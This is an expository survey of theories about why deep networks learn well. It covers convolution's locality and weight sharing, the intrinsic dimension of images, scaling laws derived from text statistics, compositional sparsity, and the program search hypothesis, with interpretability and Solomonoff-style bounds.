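A deep network can multiply 20 numbers by multiplying pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. That takes 19 multiplications in five hidden layers, or 76 units, plus a few to carry unpaired numbers forward. A network with one hidden layer needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 units, one for each choice of signs in σ(±x₁ ± x₂ … ± x₂₀). Lin and colleagues prove that no such network with a smaller, fixed number of units can approximate the product arbitrarily closely.

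The gap depends on the inputs being real numbers. If each input is 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when the inputs add up to 20, and a single sigmoid unit can check that. If each input is −1 or +1, the product is a parity, which a small network with one hidden layer can represent, though gradient descent cannot find the 20 relevant bits among many random ones. Lin and colleagues only address what networks can represent and how large they must be.

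### What convolution builds in

Convolutional networks build locality and symmetry into their weights. A layer that turns a 32 by 32 greyscale image into 1,024 outputs, one per pixel, has 1,048,576 weights if every output depends on every pixel. It has about 9,200 if each output depends only on the 3 by 3 patch around its pixel. A convolutional layer also uses the same weights for every patch, so it has 9.

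In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, convolutional networks were far more accurate than fully connected ones of similar size, but this comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from locality and how much from weight sharing. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the two on an artificial task. Each input consists of k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, with Gaussian noise added to the whole input. The label is the pattern's sign, regardless of which patch contains it.

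They compare three networks with one hidden layer of k units. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of the noise level.

| Network | Examples needed | For k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | at least 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected, separate weights for each patch | between kd and k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | at most k + d | at most 200 |

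The pattern has d unknown numbers. A fully connected network needs k times as much training data because it has to learn which inputs belong to each patch, and k times as much again because it has to learn the pattern separately in every position. Locality removes the first factor and weight sharing removes the second, so in this example each reduces the data needed by a factor of at least 50.

The lower bounds hold for training methods that have no built-in preference for particular input coordinates, such as gradient descent on a fully connected network from the usual random weights. Some such restriction is necessary because an unrestricted algorithm could make a fully connected network imitate a convolutional one. The task is also fairly easy for all three networks, since even the fully connected lower bound is only k times the number of inputs. It therefore provides little evidence about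 how convolution might overcome difficulty that grows exponentially.

Favero studies that question for very wide convolutional networks in the kernel regime. His targets are sums of functions that each depend on one small patch. If the learner's patches contain s inputs and are at least as large as the target's, the error falls with the number of examples P as

P^(−α/s),

where α measures the smoothness of the target and must not be too large. The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. With α = 1 and s = 9, halving the error takes 2^9 = 512 times as many examples, whether the input has a hundred coordinates or a million. Sharing weights changes only the constant in front. Favero derives the exponent with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and his simulations agree with it.

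Other work that Favero cites explains why symmetry contributes less. Building a symmetry into a kernel can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of transformations that leave the label unchanged. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 possible shifts if it wraps around at the edges, so building in shift symmetry can be worth up to 1,024 times as much data. But if the error falls only as P^(−1/3072), as it might for a general function of a colour image this size, that much extra data reduces it by about 0.2%. The saving can grow exponentially with the number of parts of an image that move independently. If 50 parts can each take three positions without affecting the label, there are about 7 × 10^23 combinations.

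Favero finds that a deep convolutional kernel still needs exponentially many examples when the target depends on the whole input, even if the same kind of kernel generated the target. Recognising an object usually requires combining distant parts of an image, so locality in this sense cannot fully explain why object recognition is learnable.

Locality and symmetry do not have to be built into the architecture, since training on enough data can apparently make up for their absence. Favero notes that vision transformers, which replace convolution with attention, match or exceed convolutional networks after training on large datasets.

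### Measuring the dimension of photographs

A photograph of a cup on a table changes with the position of the camera, the angle of the light and a few other quantities. The possible photographs of this scene form a surface with only as many dimensions as there are quantities to vary, however many pixels each photograph has. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data in general lie on or near such a surface, with far fewer dimensions than the input has coordinates.

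Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension from the distances between images. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^m. If an image's 20th nearest neighbour is 7% further away than its 10th, then 1.07^m = 2 and m is about 10. The method uses all of the k nearest neighbours. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is

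m = 1 / average of ln(T_k / T_j),

where the average runs over all images and over j from 1 to k − 1. An earlier version calculated a separate m for each image and averaged those. MacKay and Ghahramani corrected it in 2005 by averaging the logarithms first.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
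| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator, which turns 128 numbers into a picture. They fixed all but 10 of the numbers, so the pictures had at most 10 dimensions, and the estimates were about 10.

The figures for ImageNet are less certain. The method assumes that the data are evenly dense within each neighbourhood, which is reasonable only if the neighbours are close. If ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images were spread over a 43-dimensional surface, the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour would be around (1.28 million)^(−1/43), or 72%, of the width of the dataset. Estimates made from such distant neighbours tend to be too low, and a successful check at 10 dimensions is weak evidence that the method works at 43. The estimates also depend on how the images are prepared. When Pope and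 colleagues reduced ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and took only two categories at a time, the estimates fell to between 15 and 22.

They also tested whether dimension affects learning by training a network to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's numbers left free. The more numbers were free, the more examples the network needed to reach a given accuracy. Resizing the pictures to widths from 16 to 256 pixels made almost no difference. On real datasets, the number of examples needed broadly followed the estimated dimension, with some exceptions when there were few examples.

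However, the difficulty of a task depends on the labels as well as the dimension of the inputs. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs to CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 categories instead of 10. Its estimated dimension is slightly lower, at 11 to 23, yet the best accuracy at the time was 93.5%, compared with 99.4% for CIFAR-10. Low dimension is also not necessary for learning, since deep networks can learn the Random Hierarchy Model even when its inputs include every possible string.

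### From dimension to a scaling law

If the manifold hypothesis explains why networks learn, the manifold's dimension should also determine how fast their errors fall with more data. When P examples are spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, the typical gap between neighbours is about P^(−1/m). A learner that copies the label of the nearest example makes an error proportional to this gap if the target has a bounded slope.

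A ReLU network can do better by joining the examples with flat pieces. If the target curves smoothly, the error of a flat piece is proportional to the square of the gap between examples, which scales as P^(−2/m), so the squared error falls as P^(−4/m). Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan used this reasoning in 2020 to explain the scaling laws of neural networks, with the number of weights in place of the number of examples.

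With the ImageNet estimates of 26 to 43 dimensions, 4/m lies between 0.09 and 0.15. Favero gives measured exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for the best convolutional networks on ImageNet. The networks therefore seem to improve considerably faster than the theory predicts, though the comparison is rough because classification error is not a squared error. If the true dimension is higher than the estimates, the discrepancy is larger.

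The theory could still explain an exponent of 0.3 in 43 dimensions if the target were smoother. With r bounded derivatives, the squared error can fall as P^(−2r/m), so the target would need six or seven. But nobody has measured the smoothness of the rule that assigns labels to photographs, so we would be choosing the number of derivatives to fit the exponent.

Without such extra smoothness, 40 dimensions are still far too many. To halve its error, the learner that copies the nearest label needs 2^40 (about a trillion) times as many examples, and the one that uses flat pieces needs 2^20 (about a million) times as many. Favero adds that ordinary kernel methods can already exploit both smoothness and low dimension. But these methods often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks, so the networks must be using some other property of the data.

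### How correlations fade in text

Text is a sequence of separate symbols, so it is harder to picture as a smooth surface, but we can measure how local it is. If each word depended only on the one before it, the correlation between two words would typically shrink by a fixed factor with each step between them. If that factor were one half, less than a millionth of the correlation would remain after 20 steps.

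In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) found a much slower decline. For every pair of tokens, they compared how often the second appears n places after the first with how often this would happen by chance. They then calculated the largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures the strength of its main pattern. This value fell roughly as n^(−β), with β = 0.88 for TinyStories (stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and β = 0.94 for WikiText (Wikipedia articles). By this formula, about 7% of the correlation between neighbouring tokens in TinyStories remains at a distance of 20. The WikiText exponent applies only up to about 32 tokens, beyond which the rate of decline changes.

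A hidden hierarchy could produce power-law correlations between words. Two words n places apart in a tree have their nearest common ancestor about log n levels up. If the correlation shrinks by a fixed factor per level instead of per word, it falls as a power of n. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Lin and Tegmark for this explanation.

They calculate from β how much context a model can use. Estimates from P tokens of text have a sampling error of about 1/√P, so the correlation at distance n is detectable when n^(−β) exceeds 1/√P. The longest usable context is therefore about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. For TinyStories, doubling this length takes 3.4 times as much text.

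The benefit of a longer context depends on a second measurement, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n. As n grows, this uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ), with γ = 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. Substituting the longest usable context for n gives

loss − minimum loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText. Halving the excess loss should therefore take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText.

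Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. As a more demanding test, they plotted the loss separately for each context length. The curves looked very different, but nearly coincided when rescaled using only β and γ.

No part of the formula was fitted to the curve it predicts, but the measurement of γ relies on trained models. There are too many possible contexts to count how often each token follows each one, so the researchers used the losses of their best models as upper bounds on the uncertainty. Several kinds of model gave matching curves, including one that searches the text for earlier occurrences of the same context instead of training a network, so γ is probably a property of the text.

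The prediction also requires a learner that quickly makes good use of all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the trained transformers did so. They expect that shallow networks and kernels would not. The statistics of text therefore predict how fast a good learner improves, but they don't explain why deep networks are good learners. On some artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks improve even faster than this theory predicts.

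The experiments cover usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens. The largest language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. A power law in the loss is also weak evidence for a power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who trained models on random walks on graphs and found power-law losses even though the data had no obvious power law.

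### Local and symmetric rules that are hard to learn

These properties reduce the number of candidate rules or the amount of data needed to choose between them, but finding the right rule can still take too long. For example, suppose the input is 100 patches of 50 random bits each, and the label is the sum of 100 parities, one per patch. Each parity is −1 or +1 and is computed over the same hidden subset of positions within its patch. The rule is local, and swapping whole patches doesn't change the label.

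Gradient descent cannot learn this rule. Within a patch, the parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated, and the parities of different patches are independent, so the labels given by any two different subsets are uncorrelated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' bound on the gradient therefore applies, even to a convolutional network whose patches exactly match the target's. If one-way functions exist, replacing the parity with a pseudorandom function makes the rule infeasible for any efficient learner to learn.

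The laws of physics do not exclude such rules either. An encryption chip obeys the same local and symmetric laws as everything else. Conway's Game of Life updates every cell in a grid by one short rule based on the cell's eight neighbours, and a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation. Roberts points out that after a local law has acted on a system for long enough, local measurements often cannot distinguish the result from a truly random state.

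In text, correlations between pairs of tokens remain detectable over tens of tokens, which gives training a signal to start from. The parity example has no such signal, because every pair of input bits is uncorrelated and no single bit is correlated with the label. But correlations between tokens don't guarantee that everything in a text is learnable. If Fortnow's encrypted messages appeared in ordinary prose, the prose would still have its usual correlations, and no efficient learner could decrypt the messages.

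## Compositional structure and the program search hypothesis

Recognising an object usually requires combining distant parts of an image, so assuming that the target function depends only on small patches is too restrictive. A more general proposal is that the target can depend on every input but is a composition of many functions, each with only a few inputs. Researchers call this property compositional sparsity.

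### A tree of two-input functions

A simple example is a function of eight numbers of the form

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

The output depends on all eight numbers, but each of the functions h₁ to h₇ has only two inputs. The functions form a binary tree, and such a tree with d inputs has d − 1 functions.

In 2017, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues compared a two-layer network with a deep network whose connections follow the target function's tree. To guarantee error ε, the two-layer network needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) units, as is usual for smooth functions of d variables with r bounded derivatives. The deep network can approximate each of the tree's d − 1 two-variable functions separately, with about ε^(−2/r) units for each, so it needs about (d − 1)ε^(−2/r) in total. With d = 16, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 15 × 100 = 1,500 units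 for the deep network and 10^16 for the two-layer network.

The figure of 1,500 ignores constants and the errors that accumulate up the tree. Suppose each function's output changes by no more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs. The total error over four levels is then at most four times the error in approximating one function. Keeping the total within 0.1 means approximating each function to within 0.025, which takes about 15 × 1,600 = 24,000 units and still leaves an enormous advantage.

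The figure for two-layer networks is a worst case. The sum of 16 numbers can also be written as a tree of two-input functions, but a network can compute it with a single weighted sum. Multiplying 20 real numbers is closer to the worst case. Lin and colleagues showed that it takes over a million units in a network with one hidden layer.

### Every efficient computation qualifies

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a theory of deep learning has to include compositional sparsity. They call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built by composing polynomially many functions, each with at most c inputs, where c is a small constant. Several of these functions may use the same intermediate result, so the graph of how they connect need not be a tree.

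Poggio and Fraser conjectured that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, and Danhofer and colleagues prove it. A computation of T steps translates into a logic circuit with on the order of T log T gates. Any gate with k inputs can be replaced by a tree of k − 1 gates with two inputs each, so an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 ANDs of two bits. The whole function is then a composition of polynomially many functions of two bits. Danhofer and colleagues infer that nearly all the problems people now use networks for are compositionally sparse, and that deep networks succeed because they can exploit this structure.

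The theorem shows that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, so saying that real targets are compositionally sparse adds nothing to saying that they are efficiently computable. Compositionally sparse functions include pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict. Gradient descent also fails to learn the parity of 32 hidden bits, even though this function is a tree of only 31 two-input products. Compositional sparsity therefore explains how a network of moderate size can represent a target, but not how training finds the weights.

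The 2017 comparison avoids this difficulty by giving the deep network the right tree in advance. There are about 6 × 10^15 ways to arrange 16 inputs in a binary tree. Any of them works for a sum or a product, but a less symmetric function may require a particular one. A learner that starts with a fully connected network then has to find that tree from the data.

### Which of these functions are learnable

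Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They cite the cryptographic result and say that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. They also write that it is not entirely clear when and how a densely connected network recovers the sparse structure of its task. Their position is that many subclasses are learnable, and they name several:

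- Staircase functions, whose simple terms lead to the more complex ones. Layerwise SGD learns these in polynomial time on specially designed networks.
- Polynomials in n bits with only s terms, which a convex optimisation method can learn from about s²n examples.
- Functions that are sums of k products of bits from a known list P of candidates, which take about k·log⁴|P| examples.

The last two results concern the number of examples needed, but the computation required can still be very large. A parity is just one product of input bits, but if every such product is a candidate, the optimisation has 2^n unknown coefficients for n bits. For n = 50, that is about 10^15, so these methods are practical only when something else reduces the number of candidates.

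Architecture can also help by limiting which inputs are combined in one step. Danhofer and colleagues credit the success of convolutional networks to their use of small patches (locality), not to their use of the same weights everywhere (weight sharing). But on the artificial task of Lahoti and colleagues, weight sharing reduced the data needed by as much as locality did, which suggests that the two deserve more equal credit. Training data that include intermediate results also help, because the network can then learn each small function separately. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their steps.

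Their open questions include which diagrams a learner can infer from data, how many intermediate results it needs, whether SGD alone can find the structure, and which decomposition a network learns when a function has several. Answering the first question would come close to identifying the class that Kosoy and Daniely are looking for.

### Logical depth

An earlier proposal concerns the number of steps rather than their size. Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a piece of data as the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros and a detailed picture of a fractal both have short programs, but the fractal's program takes much longer to run.

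Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, conjecture that most real data are logically deep, meaning that short programs need a long time to generate them, and that using many computers in parallel would not shorten this time much. One of their examples is an organism, which develops over months from a comparatively short genome. They also conjecture that, for programs of the same length, deeper networks compute functions that need more successive steps. Shallow networks would then fail on real data because they compute too few steps.

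The second conjecture resembles a standard one in complexity theory, P ≠ NC, which says that some polynomial-time problems cannot be sped up drastically by parallel computing. Hoang and Guerraoui treat the success of very deep networks as strong evidence for it. They reason that if everything could be done in parallel, networks with far more than 30 layers should bring little benefit even for an input of a billion bits, because the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. However, performance was still improving in networks with over 1,200 layers.

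This evidence is weak. NC allows any fixed power of the logarithm, so when the logarithm is 30, its cube already allows 27,000 steps. Extra layers may also help for other reasons, such as making training easier. Hoang and Guerraoui concede that their central notion, logical depth that parallel computing cannot reduce, still lacks a rigorous definition.

Greater logical depth also makes learning harder, if anything. Hoang and Guerraoui suggest that cellular automata such as the Game of Life seem unpredictable because their logical depth exceeds that of our brains and networks. So real data would need enough logical depth that shallow networks fail to learn them, but not so much that deep networks fail too, and the proposal doesn't explain why they would fall in that range.

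### Solomonoff induction

If real targets are programs, the most direct way to learn them is to search through programs. Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal version of this in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction gives every possible program a starting weight that halves with each additional bit of length. It predicts by averaging the programs' predictions by weight. After each observation, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that observation.

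The method needs very little data. If a program of K bits generated the observations, the method's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about K bits, however long the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the excess averages at most about 0.001 bits per prediction. The method covers every computable rule, so no one has to choose a hypothesis class.

But the weighted average in Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, because some programs never finish and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always identify them. A time limit on each program removes this obstacle but still leaves too many programs to test. There are about 10^30 programs that are 100 bits long, roughly the size of a 12-letter word in ordinary computer text. Testing them all at 10^18 per second would take about 40,000 years.

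### Training as a search for programs

According to the program search hypothesis, training a neural network does something similar with a feasible amount of computation. On this view, deep learning works because gradient descent finds simple programs that explain the data. A "program" here is a solution built from small steps with few inputs each, so the hypothesis adds to compositional sparsity the claim that training finds such solutions. The hypothesis is fairly common among researchers at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

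The program search hypothesis would account for the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Photographs with their true labels have a compact explanation, which training finds. With random labels, the shortest program is in effect a list of the answers, so the same network memorises them. However, the simplicity account based on random weights explains the experiment in the same way. The program search hypothesis differs in its claim about what is inside the network, and the best evidence for it comes from looking there.

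### Addition on a circle

The clearest case is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. Researchers train a small transformer on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, giving it only the two numbers and the answer. The network soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues, accuracy on the remaining pairs jumps from chance to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

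Nanda and colleagues then worked out in 2023 what such a network computes:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for a handful of whole numbers k, and stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines the values for a and b using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the corresponding one for the sine, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
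3. It scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the values of k.

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. Using several values of k helps because one circle alone separates neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. With k = 1, 30 and 50 together, those scores become about −0.03 and 3.

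The researchers found each of these parts in the weights and checked their roles by removing them. The circular pattern was absent while the network memorised and formed around the time it began to generalise. This is strong evidence that a network can find a general method without seeing any intermediate steps.

This result is weaker evidence about deep learning in general. The training loss was already close to its minimum before the change, so something else must have favoured the general solution. Here it was weight decay, because the general solution needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers. The task also has an unusually neat solution.

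### Edges, wheels and cars

Olah and colleagues (2020) found a similar organisation in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. To see what a hidden unit responds to, they looked for images that activate it strongly. Units in the early layers responded to edges and simple textures, later ones to curves and corners, and later ones still to eyes, wheels and windows.

They also followed the weights between layers. A unit that detects cars has strong connections from units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, in roughly the positions these have in a picture of a car. A dog-head detector takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Many of the parts are reused, so the same edge detectors contribute to detecting wheels, faces and buildings. The network learned parts such as wheels and edges without anyone labelling them, and the way it combines them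 is what one would expect of a compositionally sparse function.

Language models also provide some evidence. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internally represents "Texas" before it arrives at "Austin".

Such clear results are still rare. In most networks, a single unit responds to several unrelated things, and researchers can explain only part of what the network does. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that a real program can look just as messy when studied with the wrong methods. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running Atari games. They measured and disabled individual transistors, but their analysis did not reveal how the chip works, even though it was running a program.

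The microprocessor example shows that failing to find a program in a network is weak evidence that the network has none. But if a program can be visible in a tidy network or hidden in a messy one, it is hard to say what a network without a program would look like, so the hypothesis needs a definition of "program" that could rule some networks out.

### Networks that resemble one another

A third kind of evidence is that separately trained networks often learn similar internal representations, even when they start from different random weights. A simple linear map can often translate the activations of a convolutional network into those of a transformer trained on the same images. The early layers of vision networks learn filters much like those in the visual cortex of primates. Supporters infer that there are only a few good programs for a task and that different searches find the same ones.

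However, networks may agree because they see the same data, whether or not they learn programs. Principal component analysis, a linear method that finds the directions in which data vary most, also gives the same answer whenever it is run on the same dataset. Models of images and text can also agree because they are trained to. CLIP places a photograph of a dog near the words "a photo of a dog" because its training rewards matching pictures with their captions.

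### What is a program, and why would training find one?

A precise version of the hypothesis would have to solve two problems. The first is how to define a program in terms of weights. Programs are discrete, and changing a single instruction can alter everything a program does, whereas weights are continuous and a network's outputs vary continuously with them. If one set of weights implements a program with a certain subroutine and another implements a program without it, moving gradually from the first set to the second changes the outputs gradually, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears.

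Defining the program by the function the network computes fails to distinguish a complete table of all 12,769 sums from the method with circles. The two give identical answers, but the hypothesis depends on their being different programs. Singular learning theory is one possible starting point for a better definition. A hidden unit that never activates has no effect on the output, so changing the weights can in effect add or remove parts of a program.

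The other problem is to explain why a local search succeeds where testing programs one by one would be hopeless. Computing the loss takes two steps. The network turns weights into a function, and a simple convex measure then gives that function's distance from the data. The same measure also works for fitting polynomials, so the explanation probably lies in the first step. Perhaps programs that share parts lie close together, with simple ones on the way to complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program piece by piece.

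Staircase functions behave in this way. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a shorter program than x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, but it takes much longer to learn because it lacks the intermediate stages. A theory of the search would therefore need a measure of how easily a program can be built up, as well as its length. Nobody has such a measure for networks in general.

### Could one say this of any method?

Critics object that the hypothesis has very little content, because a program is just a complicated curve, so any method that fits curves to data could be described as a search for programs. Others find the hypothesis obvious, because a successful network must use intermediate results and reuse its parts.

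Supporters answer that polynomial regression and decision trees search narrow classes of functions chosen to suit the problem. A neural network searches a space that contains essentially every efficiently computable function, yet it still generalises. Solomonoff induction is the standard example of a method that can, in principle, generalise from such a broad space, which it does by favouring short programs. Supporters make the surprising claim that gradient descent comes close to this, even though the loss has no term for program length.

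The program search hypothesis is right about representation. Polynomials and decision trees can also express any function of n bits, but they need exponentially many terms or branches for some functions that have small circuits. The claim about search is much less secure. Since no efficient method can find every short program, gradient descent must miss some, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which. At present it is best understood as a research programme with some striking examples and few predictions about new tasks.

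### Solomonoff-style bounds for networks

Lucius Bushnaq has tried to make the comparison with Solomonoff induction precise. In an early sketch, *Proof idea*, he proposed that Bayesian learning on a suitable network is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory, and that gradient descent approximates this Bayesian learning with less computation. He has since withdrawn the sketch, which he says ["contains many mistakes"], in favour of a more careful post.

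*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) begins with a version of Solomonoff induction that one could run in principle. It considers all programs of exactly T bits, gives them equal weight, and stops any that exceed a fixed limit on time or memory. Simple programs still have an advantage. If a program needs only 100 bits and T is 1,000, the other 900 bits can take any values without affecting it, so there are 2^900 versions of the program, which together have 2^(−100) of the total weight.

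The learner's total loss is at most that of any program in the collection plus that program's length in bits. The learner therefore predicts nearly as well as the best short, fast program. The bound does not imply that any such program predicts well. Bushnaq observes that many real prediction problems can be solved with feasible amounts of computation and says he does not know why.

For a network, volume in the space of weights takes the place of the number of programs. Let w* be any setting of the weights, and let v be the share of all settings whose predictions stay within ε of those of w*, measured in bits, on every possible input. Over N predictions, the total loss of a Bayesian learner is at most

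loss of w* + log₂(1/v) + Nε.

If v is 2^(−1,000) and ε is 0.001, the total loss over a million predictions is at most 2,000 bits higher than that of w*, or 0.002 bits per prediction.

The bound of Feder and colleagues has nearly the same form, but it requires the predictions to be close only on average over one distribution. Bushnaq's bound requires closeness on every input, which makes v smaller but allows the inputs to change over time, for example from outdoor to indoor photographs of animals.

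The guarantee is weak for such a change because it limits the total loss but not how that loss is distributed across predictions. If 500 indoor photographs follow a million outdoor ones, all 2,000 bits of loss that the guarantee allows could fall on those 500. That averages 4 bits per photograph, while assigning equal probability to yes and no gives a loss of only 1 bit. The guarantee also assumes that the learner sees the correct label after every prediction, but a deployed network usually doesn't.

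### Where the analogy breaks down

The bound covers Bayesian learning but not gradient descent. It holds for any family of functions with adjustable constants, including polynomials, so it isn't specific to programs. A comment on *Proof idea* similarly points out that the classical bound for Solomonoff induction holds whenever the true rule's starting weight is above zero.

Bushnaq offers two conjectures connecting networks with programs. The first is that a learner that averages over programs can do about as well as one that averages over networks. He thinks something like this is true, since a program can simulate a network. The second is the reverse, that a learner using networks can do about as well as one using programs. He expects this to fail for networks in general but thinks it might hold for some, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps.

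He has not managed to prove it even for those. A computer never reads the bits left over after a short program, but unused weights in a network still feed into the computation, and it is difficult to keep them from affecting the output at every possible value. His attempts so far multiply the length of the program by a factor greater than 1. Doubling the length, for example, would lower the share of a 100-bit program from 2^(−100) to 2^(−200). The network would then favour simple programs even more strongly, but it would need more data to learn any given program.

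Another approach is to find the smallest weights that can compute a function. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function whose shortest program has K bits, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, in units of δ², approaches K/log₂K as K grows. For a million-bit program, that is about 50,000.

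The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. A weight with fixed precision stores only a few bits, but specifying which of roughly n units it connects to takes about log₂n more. A network with n non-zero weights therefore corresponds to a program of about n·log₂n bits. Musat also proves the converse by packing a program into the pattern of connections. So among networks that compute the same function, the one with the smallest weights is nearly as compact as the shortest program.

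This strengthens the case that weight decay favours simple programs, as it does in modular addition. But the theorem concerns the best possible weights, and no training method can always find them, because such a method could be used to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do. The theorem also lets the looped network run for any number of steps, whereas an ordinary network has a fixed number of layers and so cannot run a short program that takes a very long time. Musat's preliminary work suggests that Bayesian learning with the usual random weights does not reproduce Solomonoff's weighting of functions, which counts against the second of Bushnaq's conjectures.
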